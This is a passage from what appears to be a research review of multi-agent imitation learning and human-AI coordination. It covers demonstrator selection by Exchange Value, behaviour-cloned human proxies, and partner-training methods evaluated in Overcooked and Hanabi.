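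Some archives are anonymous, so players cannot be identified across games and have to be clustered by how they behaved. This may work for a cooking game, where a player's skill is visible in their actions, but it is riskier in a social dilemma, where conditional and unconditional cooperators can have identical records.

### What the selected clones achieved

Once every demonstrator has an Exchange Value, the rest is ordinary behaviour cloning with some of the data left out. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the recorded situations and actions of player $i$, the clone minimises

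$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i:\, EV_i > c}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $c$ is a threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile in a commons game, the 67th in Overcooked and the 50th in the combat game StarCraft. The clones thus learned from roughly the top tenth, third and half of the demonstrators.

The largest reported gain came in the commons game, a social dilemma in which players draw on a shared resource. The group's score is the amount left at the end, so a higher score reflects more restraint. With 12 agents, the selective clones finished with a pool of 10,577, compared with 2,694 for clones of all the demonstrators.

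The difference was much smaller in Overcooked, which tests coordination. On human recordings from Cramped Room, the selective clones scored 170.9 points, clones of the high-scoring groups 163.3, and plain clones 153.3. Each soup earns 20 points, so selecting individuals added less than one soup over plain cloning and less than half a soup over selecting groups. One likely reason is that the human players all wanted to make soup, so the recordings contained less harmful behaviour to filter out.

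The selective clones also did better in StarCraft, and they outperformed offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without further play. Group selection beat individual selection in one case, scoring 14.6 against 12.4 on a simulated dataset with adversarial players in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Both scores amount to less than one soup per game, so this exception is weak evidence of which method is better, but it shows that finding the right individuals doesn't guarantee that they will work as a team.

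In all these tests, copies of one learned policy played every role, so a good score shows that the selected behaviour works well with itself. Even this can be somewhat difficult. If only cook A passes the threshold, the test pairs two clones of A, but the archive has no game between two players like A. The clones might both reach for the same onion, for example. But they share the same habits, which an independently trained partner or a live person would not. The study is good evidence that selection improves imitation, but it doesn't test transfer to new partners.

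### Other ways to select

Contribution is different from personal success. In the public goods game, the lone free rider ended with the most tokens, so copying the top earner would mean copying the free rider. If the group's score is its total wealth, replacing the free rider with a full contributor raises the score from 116 to 128, so contributors have higher Exchange Values. *When groups attract* (2026) models evolving populations whose simulated members can imitate successful individuals or successful groups, and can change which they do. Populations that supported more cooperation also tended to support more imitation of groups, and each reinforced the other. The model has no trained agents, but it supports judging behaviour by what it does for the group.

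Credit can also be assigned to individuals at each timestep. *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) addresses teams whose members differ greatly in skill, such as a practised and an unpractised worker each steering one of two robot arms to lift the same object. A neural network learns to split the team's reward into individual shares. The learner then samples individual recordings with high estimated returns more often, and agents of the same type can learn from each other's recordings.

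On a StarCraft map with three allied units, the teams in the low-quality data averaged 2.9 points, and plain clones also scored 2.9. The strongest rival offline method reached 5.2, and Tian and colleagues' method reached 11.1. They also tried exchanging recordings between agents at random, which did no better than leaving them in place. The gain therefore seems to depend on knowing whose play was good. As in the Franzmeyer study, the score is for a team that learned together.

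More recent work has gone back to selecting whole games. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) ask a language model which of two recorded team games is better, train a reward estimate on the answers, and use it to rank all the games. The top games become the expert set, which the learner tries to match. The other games stay in the training data with less influence, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the learner should also resemble the full collection. This is milder than a threshold, which gives everyone below it a weight of zero. But the method ranks the team's joint play, so a player who contributes little to a top-ranked game still counts as an expert.

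### What selection removes

A skilled pair rarely makes mistakes, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Ross and colleagues showed that cloning errors do much less damage when a player can recover from them, but a clone needs examples to learn how. With an unfamiliar partner, it will also have to recover from the partner's mistakes, such as putting the wrong soup on a burner or hesitating in a doorway and blocking it. Weak demonstrators' games may contain many such situations.

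Research on single robots gives this worry some support. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill, and found that robots became more robust when people deliberately recorded recoveries and corrections alongside complete demonstrations. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) filters parts of demonstrations rather than whole ones, using recordings by five non-expert users. Moderate pruning helped, but heavier pruning discarded useful data and lowered the success rate. In its scores, an error appears as a jump in deviation, followed by a phase in which the demonstrator corrects it. The method does not yet select these recoveries for training.

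Selecting demonstrations by quality can also keep the wrong strategy. In one experiment from *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the recordings, demonstrators slid the bin into place, and in the rest they picked it up and repositioned it first. For the test, the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change the robot could not see, so that sliding became unreliable. A robot trained on all the recordings failed every time because it always slid the bin. Filters based on demonstration quality did not help, because they wrongly rated the more variable pick-and-place recordings as worse.

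The method that did help estimates how the robot's expected score would change if a given demonstration had slightly more weight in training. It uses trial runs, here 25 at most, and traces each failure back to the demonstrations that encouraged it. Robots trained on the data it selected succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. The trial runs took place with the altered bin, whereas an Exchange Value measures how a demonstrator did with the *old* partners. By analogy, selecting by Exchange Value could favour a habit that fails with new partners.

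How many recordings you can remove without hurting performance also varies by task. About 15% of them were enough for the best performance on a simple lifting task, but on another task, removing almost any recordings made the robot worse.

In social dilemmas, selection may also remove the players who can deal with free riders. An example is the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with an archive of three players: an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector. The group's score is the pair's total points. The two cooperative players earn 60 together. The unconditional cooperator and the defector earn 50, all of which goes to the defector. Tit-for-tat and the defector earn only 23.

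| Player | Average total of own pairs | Total of the other pair | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 55 | 23 | +32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 41.5 | 50 | −8.5 |
| Constant defector | 36.5 | 60 | −23.5 |

Any threshold at or above zero leaves only the unconditional cooperator, whom a defector can exploit in every round. The tit-for-tat player drops out because its retaliation lowered the group's total. Retaliation benefits a group only if it changes somebody's behaviour, and this defector never changes. If the score counted the rounds in which both players cooperate, the two cooperative players would instead tie at +5 and the defector would get −10.

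Conventions cause a similar loss in common-payoff games. Suppose that three of four players in the left-right game always go left and one always goes right. Each of the three has an Exchange Value of about +3.3 and the fourth has −10, although going right takes no less skill. A clone of all four goes left three quarters of the time, so it can expect 7.5 points out of 10 with a stranger who goes left and 2.5 with one who goes right. A clone of only the top three gets 10 with the first stranger and 0 with the second. Copying only the top players makes the clone a better partner for people who act like the majority of the demonstrators and a worse one for everyone else.

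### What it keeps

For work with new partners, the best argument for the Exchange Value may be that it filters out players rather than games, so a strong player's low-scoring games stay in the training data. In the example of the three cooks, group selection would keep the 10-point game and train on both A's and B's play in it. Individual selection would keep only A's play, but would include the 6-point game with C. That game shows how the strongest cook copes with the weakest, and group selection would discard it because of its score.

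In a large archive with mixed pairs, a strong contributor's recordings could include many examples of good play with weak or awkward partners, but they will include few if players mostly choose partners of similar skill. The Exchange Value cannot be used to distinguish these archives once clustering has filled in the missing pairs, so anyone hoping for transfer should check who the selected players actually played with.

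The points above apply to clones that are themselves the final players. Selection looks less attractive when a clone is the practice partner for training a best response, because a learner that practises only with excellent partners gets no practice with poor ones. Demonstrators who aren't worth imitating may therefore still be useful as training partners.

### The missing experiment

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have selected individual demonstrators from a multi-agent archive by their contribution or prosociality, trained a policy on them, and tested it with partners not seen in training. Researchers have filtered reasoning traces for language models and rewarded agents for prosociality, but neither approach tests this kind of selection.

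*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed dataset how to work with new teammates and gives statistical guarantees against undesirable behaviour that the programmer defines beforehand. The method chooses among candidate policies rather than demonstrators, using a description of how the other players might act.

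Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built a test on Overcooked V2 that keeps training and test teammates strictly separate. The training teammates learned by reinforcement learning, and the test teammates follow hand-written rules. The tested agents are sequence models, which are supposed to use the history of play to adapt to a teammate without retraining. Some learned from complete learning histories, from random to expert play, and others from expert actions. Both kinds often did worse than random baselines with unseen teammates, and neither clearly improved as the games went on. Leaving poor play in the data is evidently not enough for transfer. But the poor play in those histories came largely from the learner's own early attempts, which is different from skilled play beside a poor partner.

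Researchers could run the missing experiment on such a benchmark. They would divide the recorded players into demonstrators and test partners, then remove every game that included players from both groups, so that no clone was trained on games with the test partners. They would use the demonstrators' remaining games to train four clones: one on all the demonstrators, one on the members of the best groups, one on the players with the highest Exchange Values, and one on randomly chosen players with the same amount of data as the third. The random selection would control for the loss of data from filtering, which can make a clone worse by itself.

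Each clone would then play with a group of held-out partners. Exchange Values can be used in this test as well as in training. The clone replaces a random member of a held-out group, and the average change in the group's score measures the clone's value as a partner to strangers. The researchers would need to report results separately for weak partners, partners with other conventions and free riders, since an overall average could hide a failure with any one type. In a social dilemma, they would also need to report the clone's own payoff, because the group's total can rise while the clone is being exploited.

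The main comparison is between these scores and those the same clones get with copies of themselves. If the clone of top contributors leads in both, selection improves transfer. If it leads with its copies but scores lower than the plain clone with weak strangers, the discarded games contained something it needed. If its lead over the group-selected clone is largest with weak partners, that would suggest the strong demonstrators' games with weak partners were worth keeping.

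A fifth clone could select demonstrations by their effect on trial games with new partners, as *CUPID* does, provided that those partners do not appear again in the final test. This would be harder with human data, because Carroll and colleagues' roughly 16 games per kitchen are too few to divide up in this way. A first version would probably have to use simulated demonstrators, because researchers can set their skill and willingness to cooperate.

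## Copies of human players tested in Overcooked and Hanabi

Training an agent as a best response to a clone of human players goes back to Carroll and colleagues, whose Overcooked experiment is still the usual reference point. Its best-known result, that human data make an agent a better partner for people, is based on a small number of recordings.

### Two clones from one pool of players

Pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played each kitchen for about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of a test game. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, for example 220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, 76 in all. Because they filtered by joint score, they also excluded good players who had very weak partners.

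The training clone and the human proxy each learned from a random half of a kitchen's games, about 18,000 recorded steps. Carroll and colleagues trained five versions of each and picked one of each by hand. They required the proxy to score slightly higher than the clone, because real people would presumably do better than copies of them. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones for Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring scored about as well as an average person. The clones for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit did much worse.

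Learners that practised with a competent clone from the start often let it earn all the points and never became good at cooking. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually brought in the clone. They skipped self-play in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone and the learner has to do its share.

### Results with the proxy

Four kinds of agent played with the proxy: self-play agents, agents from a population of three, the clone itself, and the best response to the clone. The three agents in the population trained with each other, and modified copies of the best one regularly replaced the worst. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with the proxy as its practice partner, whose results show roughly how well any agent could do with that proxy.

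The self-play and population agents scored extremely well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone. The clone usually scored between these agents and the best response, which scored higher than all of them but lower than the agent that had practised with the proxy.

The agents' behaviour suggests where the difference came from. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. While their partner filled the other pot, they stood waiting for the partner to deliver a soup from the top one. The best response used both pots, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents expected players to move in one direction around the ring and kept colliding with a partner who went the other way. The best response kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow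 the partner's route when carrying onions.

A best response can also depend too heavily on its clone. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a planning program that calculated the best reply to its partner's predicted moves. The planner did well when it based its predictions on the proxy, but when it used the training clone instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the calculation manageable, every program in this test always took its most likely action, so nothing broke the loop. Although the two clones came from the same pool of players, they differed enough that an agent that relied on exact predictions failed. The agents trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a clone that varied its moves, which may have protected them.

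### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people. Each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, either self-play, population or best response. The best response scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Across all kitchens, scores differed significantly by kind of agent ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$), and the best response beat both self-play ($p = 0.01$) and the population agents ($p < 0.01$). In some kitchens, a person playing with the best response also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

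The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. One likely reason is that people adapt to their partner, which helps self-play agents most because their habits are the oddest. Carroll and colleagues attribute the differences between kitchens largely to the quality of the clones. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so the agent trained with it had learned to expect behavior that people didn't show.

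These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many the person was apparently testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way. When the uncooperative games are included, the best response still beats the population agents, but its lead over self-play narrowly misses significance ($p = 0.06$). The overall effect falls to $F(2,250) = 4.10$. The paper also gives $p < 0.01$ for this, but the correct value is about 0.02. Leaving out people who weren't trying to cook is reasonable in a study of coordination, but it means the headline result covers only willing partners.

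The clone never played with people, so its ranking is based only on games with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues argue that where the best response outscored human pairs, it would also have outscored a clone, because a clone seldom does better than its demonstrators. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the kitchens where the best response did not beat human pairs. It also doesn't show whether a clone would be a better partner for people than a self-play agent.

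The study offers some evidence that what the clones learned carried over. They learned from recordings of people playing with people, yet they predicted fairly well what new people did when playing with programs. The self-play agents predicted the same moves poorly.

### Was it the human data?

Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. Clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so a learner that practises with a clone sees a wider range of situations. Perhaps any erratic partner would have worked, whether or not it resembled a person.

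They think this unlikely for two reasons. First, population training is supposed to make agents more robust, but the population agents had the same trouble as the self-play agents. Second, a planning program can work out a move in any situation, but the one that assumed an optimal partner still did badly with the proxy. The first argument is weak, since three learners that all train together may not vary much. The second is better, because the planner's losses must have come from wrong expectations about its partner. A direct test would be to train with a partner that is as erratic as the clone but contains no human data. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, comes close to this.

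Carroll and colleagues also suspected that self-play might do better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) trained such agents on kitchens drawn from about ten trillion possible layouts and tested them in five selected ones. The test partner was a program that simulated a person, with settings fitted to human data or chosen by hand to look human. The clones learned from 20 of this program's games, each in a different kitchen. They also had to learn from all 910 numbers describing the scene, because nobody had picked out the useful features for them.

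The plain clone, paired with a copy of itself, delivered no soups in any of the five kitchens. The best response to it did worse with the simulated person than a self-play agent did, the opposite of the 2019 result. Yang and colleagues then started the clone from a self-play agent's network, so it could already cook and needed the recordings only to learn how people differ from an ideal player. Best responses to these clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by small margins.

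The clone that could not finish a soup had almost the same cross-entropy loss as the good clones, so loss alone would not have revealed the failure. More than half of a human player's actions in this game are "wait", and the clone kept its loss low largely by giving waiting too much probability.

So training a best response is only worthwhile if the clone can play the game. It is less clear how much the clone's resemblance to humans helps. The small margins suggest that much of the benefit in these kitchens came from general competence, but the simulated person differed from an ideal player mainly in being slow, and real people may have habits that matter more than slowness.

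### Human proxies for Hanabi

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by Dizdarević and colleagues tests the same idea with far more data and a harder game. Its human proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from hanab.live. All the players followed the H-group conventions, a documented collection of techniques for giving and reading hints, which people learn in stages and combine in their own ways. Players from a different community might play quite differently.

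Contestants get a small sample that includes 1,858 two-player games, with 1,000 for training and 858 for validation (choosing between finished versions of an agent). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) compared these games, which had an average score of 23.45, with a separate collection from the same site, which had an average of 18.52. The challenge's average was higher because its sample contains no game with a score below 13 and none in which the team lost all its lives. The lowest score in the full two-player collection is 1, so lost games seem to be missing there too. The clones therefore had few examples of how people play when a game is going badly.

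Cloning alone produced unreliable players, even from the full collection. The two clones for two-player games averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves but scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of games. They had less than half as many recordings to learn from, and they matched the human's move only about half the time, compared with two thirds for the two-player clones. A team has only three lives, and each wrong move also leaves the other clones with a game history that no human team would have produced.

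These clones scored much higher with better partners. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 when its two teammates were finished proxies. It had learned a good deal about how people play, but needed partners who did not add to its mistakes. This is roughly what we would expect from Ross and colleagues' bound in the section on theory, since errors do less damage when the rest of the team can recover from them.

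To turn the clones into reliable proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training them by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. The new policy $\pi_\theta$ starts out identical to the clone and then minimises

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)$$

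Here $\tau$ is everything the player has seen and done so far in the game, and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which rewards high scores. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tau)}$$

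Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and discards with probability 0.2. The penalty is 0.04 if the new policy shifts these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.83 if it shifts them to 0.2 and 0.8. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four final proxies, so the score counted for more than resemblance to the clone.

The proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. Their average scores were 22.55 and 22.97 with two players, and 20.88 and 21.21 with three. In the two-player versions, their accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points.

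The penalty matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues trained several policies from one two-player clone and varied only $\lambda$:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone before further training | – | – | 67% |
| 0.00 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
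| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to play well with itself but badly with the clone it had started from. Starting from human play is evidently not enough to preserve human conventions, because reinforcement learning will replace them with others that work equally well between copies of the policy. But a very strong penalty preserves some of the clone's fragility.

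In further checks, the proxies gave hints about as often as people do and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. In one game that Dizdarević and colleagues analysed move by move, a proxy followed the H-group conventions 88% of the time. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies with live players, so it is still unclear how well the proxies stand in for people.

### The leaderboard

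Each contestant plays 1,000 games with the proxies under strict scoring. These are the average scores of the main agents that Dizdarević and colleagues tested:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | small sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone with regularised reinforcement learning | small sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to the clone | small sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
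| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies themselves | full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The two agents trained on the full collection serve only as reference points. One of them, the best response, practised with a clone trained on the same games as the proxies. Its score of 22.59 therefore shows how well the method works when the practice partner closely resembles the test partner, and is poor evidence of transfer. The small sample comes from the same community, so the agents trained on it also had an advantage over those that saw no human games.

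Off-belief learning used no human data, yet it outscored every agent that had only the small sample of human games. Fictitious Co-Play, which also uses no human data, scored only 14.01 with two players. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot yet make good use of a small set of human games.

In the newest scores with these proxies, from November 2026, Chirra and colleagues measured 19.70 for off-belief learning and 21.75 for a neural network that learned partly from a program written by a language model. The proxies score 23.80 with each other in their set-up, rather than 22.76, so it is safer to compare the two new figures with each other than with the leaderboard.

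### Off-belief learning

A hint that a card is green is true whoever gives it, but only a convention can make it also mean "play this card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to rely on the literal content alone. At each turn, the agent chooses the best action on the assumption that all *past* moves came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and that all *future* moves, its partner's included, will come from the policy $\pi_1$ that it is learning. If $\pi_0$ moves at random, there was no reason behind the choice of hint, so the agent cannot read anything into it. But because it expects sensible play from now on, it still learns to give hints that are useful when taken literally. In symbols, the value of a position in which player $i$ has seen $h_i$ is

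$$V(h_i) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)\; J(\pi_1 \mid h)$$

where $P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of a full history $h$, hidden cards included, if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far, and $J(\pi_1 \mid h)$ is the expected score from there on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The training can then be repeated with $\pi_1$ in the place of $\pi_0$. The resulting level-2 agent assumes that its partner's earlier hints were sensible ones, and further levels add further steps of such reasoning.

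Hu and colleagues prove that a given $\pi_0$ leads to only one $\pi_1$ if the agent's choices keep a fixed amount of randomness. Independent runs should therefore reach the same policy, whereas self-play can settle on any of many conventions. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Self-play agents use the light, but about half take "on" to mean dog and the rest take it to mean cat, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 points with any partner from another run.

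In two-player Hanabi, the level-1 agents averaged 20.92 with their own copies and 20.85 with agents from other training runs, so a team can get most of the available points without any conventions. The level-4 agents, the version on the leaderboard, averaged 24.10 and 23.76. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with a clone of players from an online board-game site. The average score with the clone rose from 13.56 at level 1 to 16.76 at level 4, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play. The agents also became more like the clone in how much information they had about a card before playing it.

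Human conventions presumably suit these agents because many such conventions build on the literal meaning of a hint. But Chirra and colleagues measured a score of only 5.19 when the level-4 agents played with the convention-following bot described earlier. Off-belief learning also needs a simulator that can continue a game from imagined positions, and its guarantee holds only if players take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, such as a single round of the left-right game, it is the same as self-play. A programmer can get around this by putting simultaneous moves into an artificial order, but the order can change the resulting policy. Overcooked players move simultaneously, so the method's success in Hanabi may not carry over.

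### Why the two games differ

In both games, an agent trained as a best response to a clone of human players generally did better than the clone itself. The difference was moderate in Overcooked and very large in two-player Hanabi, where the clone averaged 2.12 points and a best response built from the same recordings averaged 19.41. The best response scored higher, but it did not play like a person. When Dizdarević and colleagues tested how well the agents predicted human moves, its cross-entropy loss was 10.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 50,000 for the move the person made. The clone's loss was 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42.

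The Hanabi clone was a weak player, but it could still be a good practice partner. It picked the human move 46% of the time, so it probably gave and followed many hints in the usual way. A learner could pick up these conventions and find ways to keep the clone out of trouble, while the learner's own skill came from reinforcement learning. The clone itself has no such protection from its blunders. The best response to a failed clone did very badly in Yang and colleagues' kitchens, but that clone mostly waited, so a learner could pick up little from it.

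With two players, regularised reinforcement learning improved from 12.76 with the small sample to 22.76 with the full collection, while the best response gained only about 3 points. Responding to a clone was therefore the better use of limited data. This advantage disappeared with three players. Both methods gained about 7 points from the full collection, and the best response scored lower than the regularised clone with the small sample. A three-player learner sometimes trains with two unreliable clones as teammates, which may be too many for it to compensate for. The clones and regularised clones also had networks that could remember earlier turns, while the best responses did not, and memory may matter more with three players.

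Cloning worked tolerably in Overcooked and failed in Hanabi, but the amount of data does not explain the difference. An Overcooked clone had about 18,000 recorded steps per kitchen, while the 1,000 Hanabi training games contain about 65,000 moves, more than three times as many.

Hidden information is a more likely cause. Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, so a clone can often choose a reasonable action from where the players, onions and pots are. A Hanabi clone must infer its own cards from its partner's hints, some of them many turns old, and make moves that its partner can interpret while also working from hints. Hanabi has far more possible histories than Overcooked has kitchen scenes, so a small sample covers few of them.

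Mistakes are also penalized more heavily in Hanabi. An Overcooked player who walks into a partner loses a few timesteps but keeps every point already earned, and Carroll and colleagues had given their clones a rule for getting unstuck. In Hanabi, the third failed play reduces the score to zero. The small-sample clone's median score with the proxies was zero, so the team lost all its points in at least half of its games. Partial scoring would have raised the scores for the same play, but it would not have made the clone a good partner.

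The two games differ in their rules, scoring, number of recordings and the input the clones receive, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes. Overcooked V2 would allow a better-controlled test because it restricts what each cook can see. Researchers could record the same people in the same kitchens with and without the restriction, train clones and best responses on equal amounts of data, and check whether the gap between clones and best responses widens when the view is restricted.

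## Experiments with human partners

Carroll and colleagues' user study did not show whether practice with a clone helps because the clone resembles a person or because it is less predictable than a self-play partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested how much variety alone helps. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, produces varied practice partners without any recordings of people.

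### Varied partners without human data

Training has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn the soup game by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, but they can still settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round a loop. The programmer keeps three versions of each agent: one from before any training, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_{96}$, which no longer learn:

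$$\pi_{\text{FCP}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The partners can't adapt to the learner, so the learner has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, which lets it respond to what a partner did earlier in the game.

Training with the unfinished versions as well as the finished ones more than doubled the agent's average score with a human proxy. In games of 540 timesteps, the agent and the proxy delivered 10.6 soups on average. The average fell to 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners, which were all skilled but had different habits. The number of agents in the first stage mattered less. The average was 8.4 soups with four agents, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

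They then recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five standard kitchens, with agents from every training method. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, equivalent to three or four soups a game.

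Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other agent, including the best response to a clone ($p < 0.001$), and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. The best response still beat self-play, as it had in Carroll and colleagues' study, but it did not score significantly better than an agent from a population of 32 trained together. This undermines one of Carroll and colleagues' arguments against the variety explanation, because that argument rested on a population of only three.

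The participants' preferences were less clear than the scores. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the best response, but the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred other agents. They clearly preferred the best response to the population agent ($p = 0.003$), although the two had delivered about the same number of soups. Practice with a clone may have made the best response more pleasant to play with without making the team faster.

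Some differences in the agents' behavior help explain the scores. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The other agents, including the best response, strongly favored one pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more of its time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it and its partner got in each other's way less often.

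Strouse and colleagues trained their clones on too few human demonstrations to show that such demonstrations are useless. They recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and divided them between the practice clone and the human proxy. They saw no noticeable difference in how well their clones performed. Still, the agent that theirs beat was a best response to a clone trained on only two or three games per kitchen. They suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

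### Human experts as the benchmark in Hanabi

Recordings of human play are plentiful in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The average score in these games was 15.88. The clone averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself, and a plain best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it. Hu and colleagues took this high score as a warning that the best response might have learned to exploit oddities of the clone that real people don't share.

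They therefore built a second agent, piKL3, that stays closer to human play. It relies on search, in which a program simulates how the game might continue after each possible move $a$ and estimates the expected final score, $Q(\tau, a)$, given the history $\tau$. Ordinary search picks the move with the highest estimate. Human-regularised search also takes into account how likely a person would be to make the move:

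$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Q(\tau,a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and discards with probability 0.2, while the search estimates that discarding is worth one point more. The probability of discarding rises to only 0.22 with $\lambda = 10$, but to 0.40 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.65 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore changes an ordinary human player into a stronger one that still has human habits.

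Hu and colleagues used this idea three times. They generated 250,000 new games with values of $\lambda$ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, and used them to train an improved clone that can play at several levels of skill. They then trained a best response to the improved clone, with a small bonus for moves that a person would be likely to make. Finally, when playing with people, the agent searched before each move to catch blunders in positions that did not occur in training.

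To test the agents, they recruited 56 players of all levels from forums, social media and chat groups. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat, usernames were random, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not give them away. These are the average scores under strict scoring:

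| Level of the recruited player | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts were. Each average in the top row has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, however, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance. The results by skill level are more informative. Two experts who had never met averaged 23.14 points, about six more than an expert paired with the plain best response. Beginners and intermediate players scored about five points lower with an expert than with either agent, though the standard errors for these groups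 are large.

An expert's skill therefore transferred very well to other experts and rather badly to everyone else. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that experts have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they recognise quickly. The agents showed the opposite pattern because experts mostly play on other websites and were rare in the training data. Both experts and agents played best with partners who resembled the people they had learned from. The experts were also at some disadvantage because many usually play with people they know and discuss strategy after each game.

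Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two agents in the first experiment, so they invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the agents. Over more than 100 games per agent, experts averaged 21.21 points with the plain best response and 22.23 with piKL3 ($p = 0.097$). They achieved perfect scores in 23% of games with the plain best response and 32% with piKL3 ($p = 0.058$). Staying close to human play probably helped, but neither result is conclusive.

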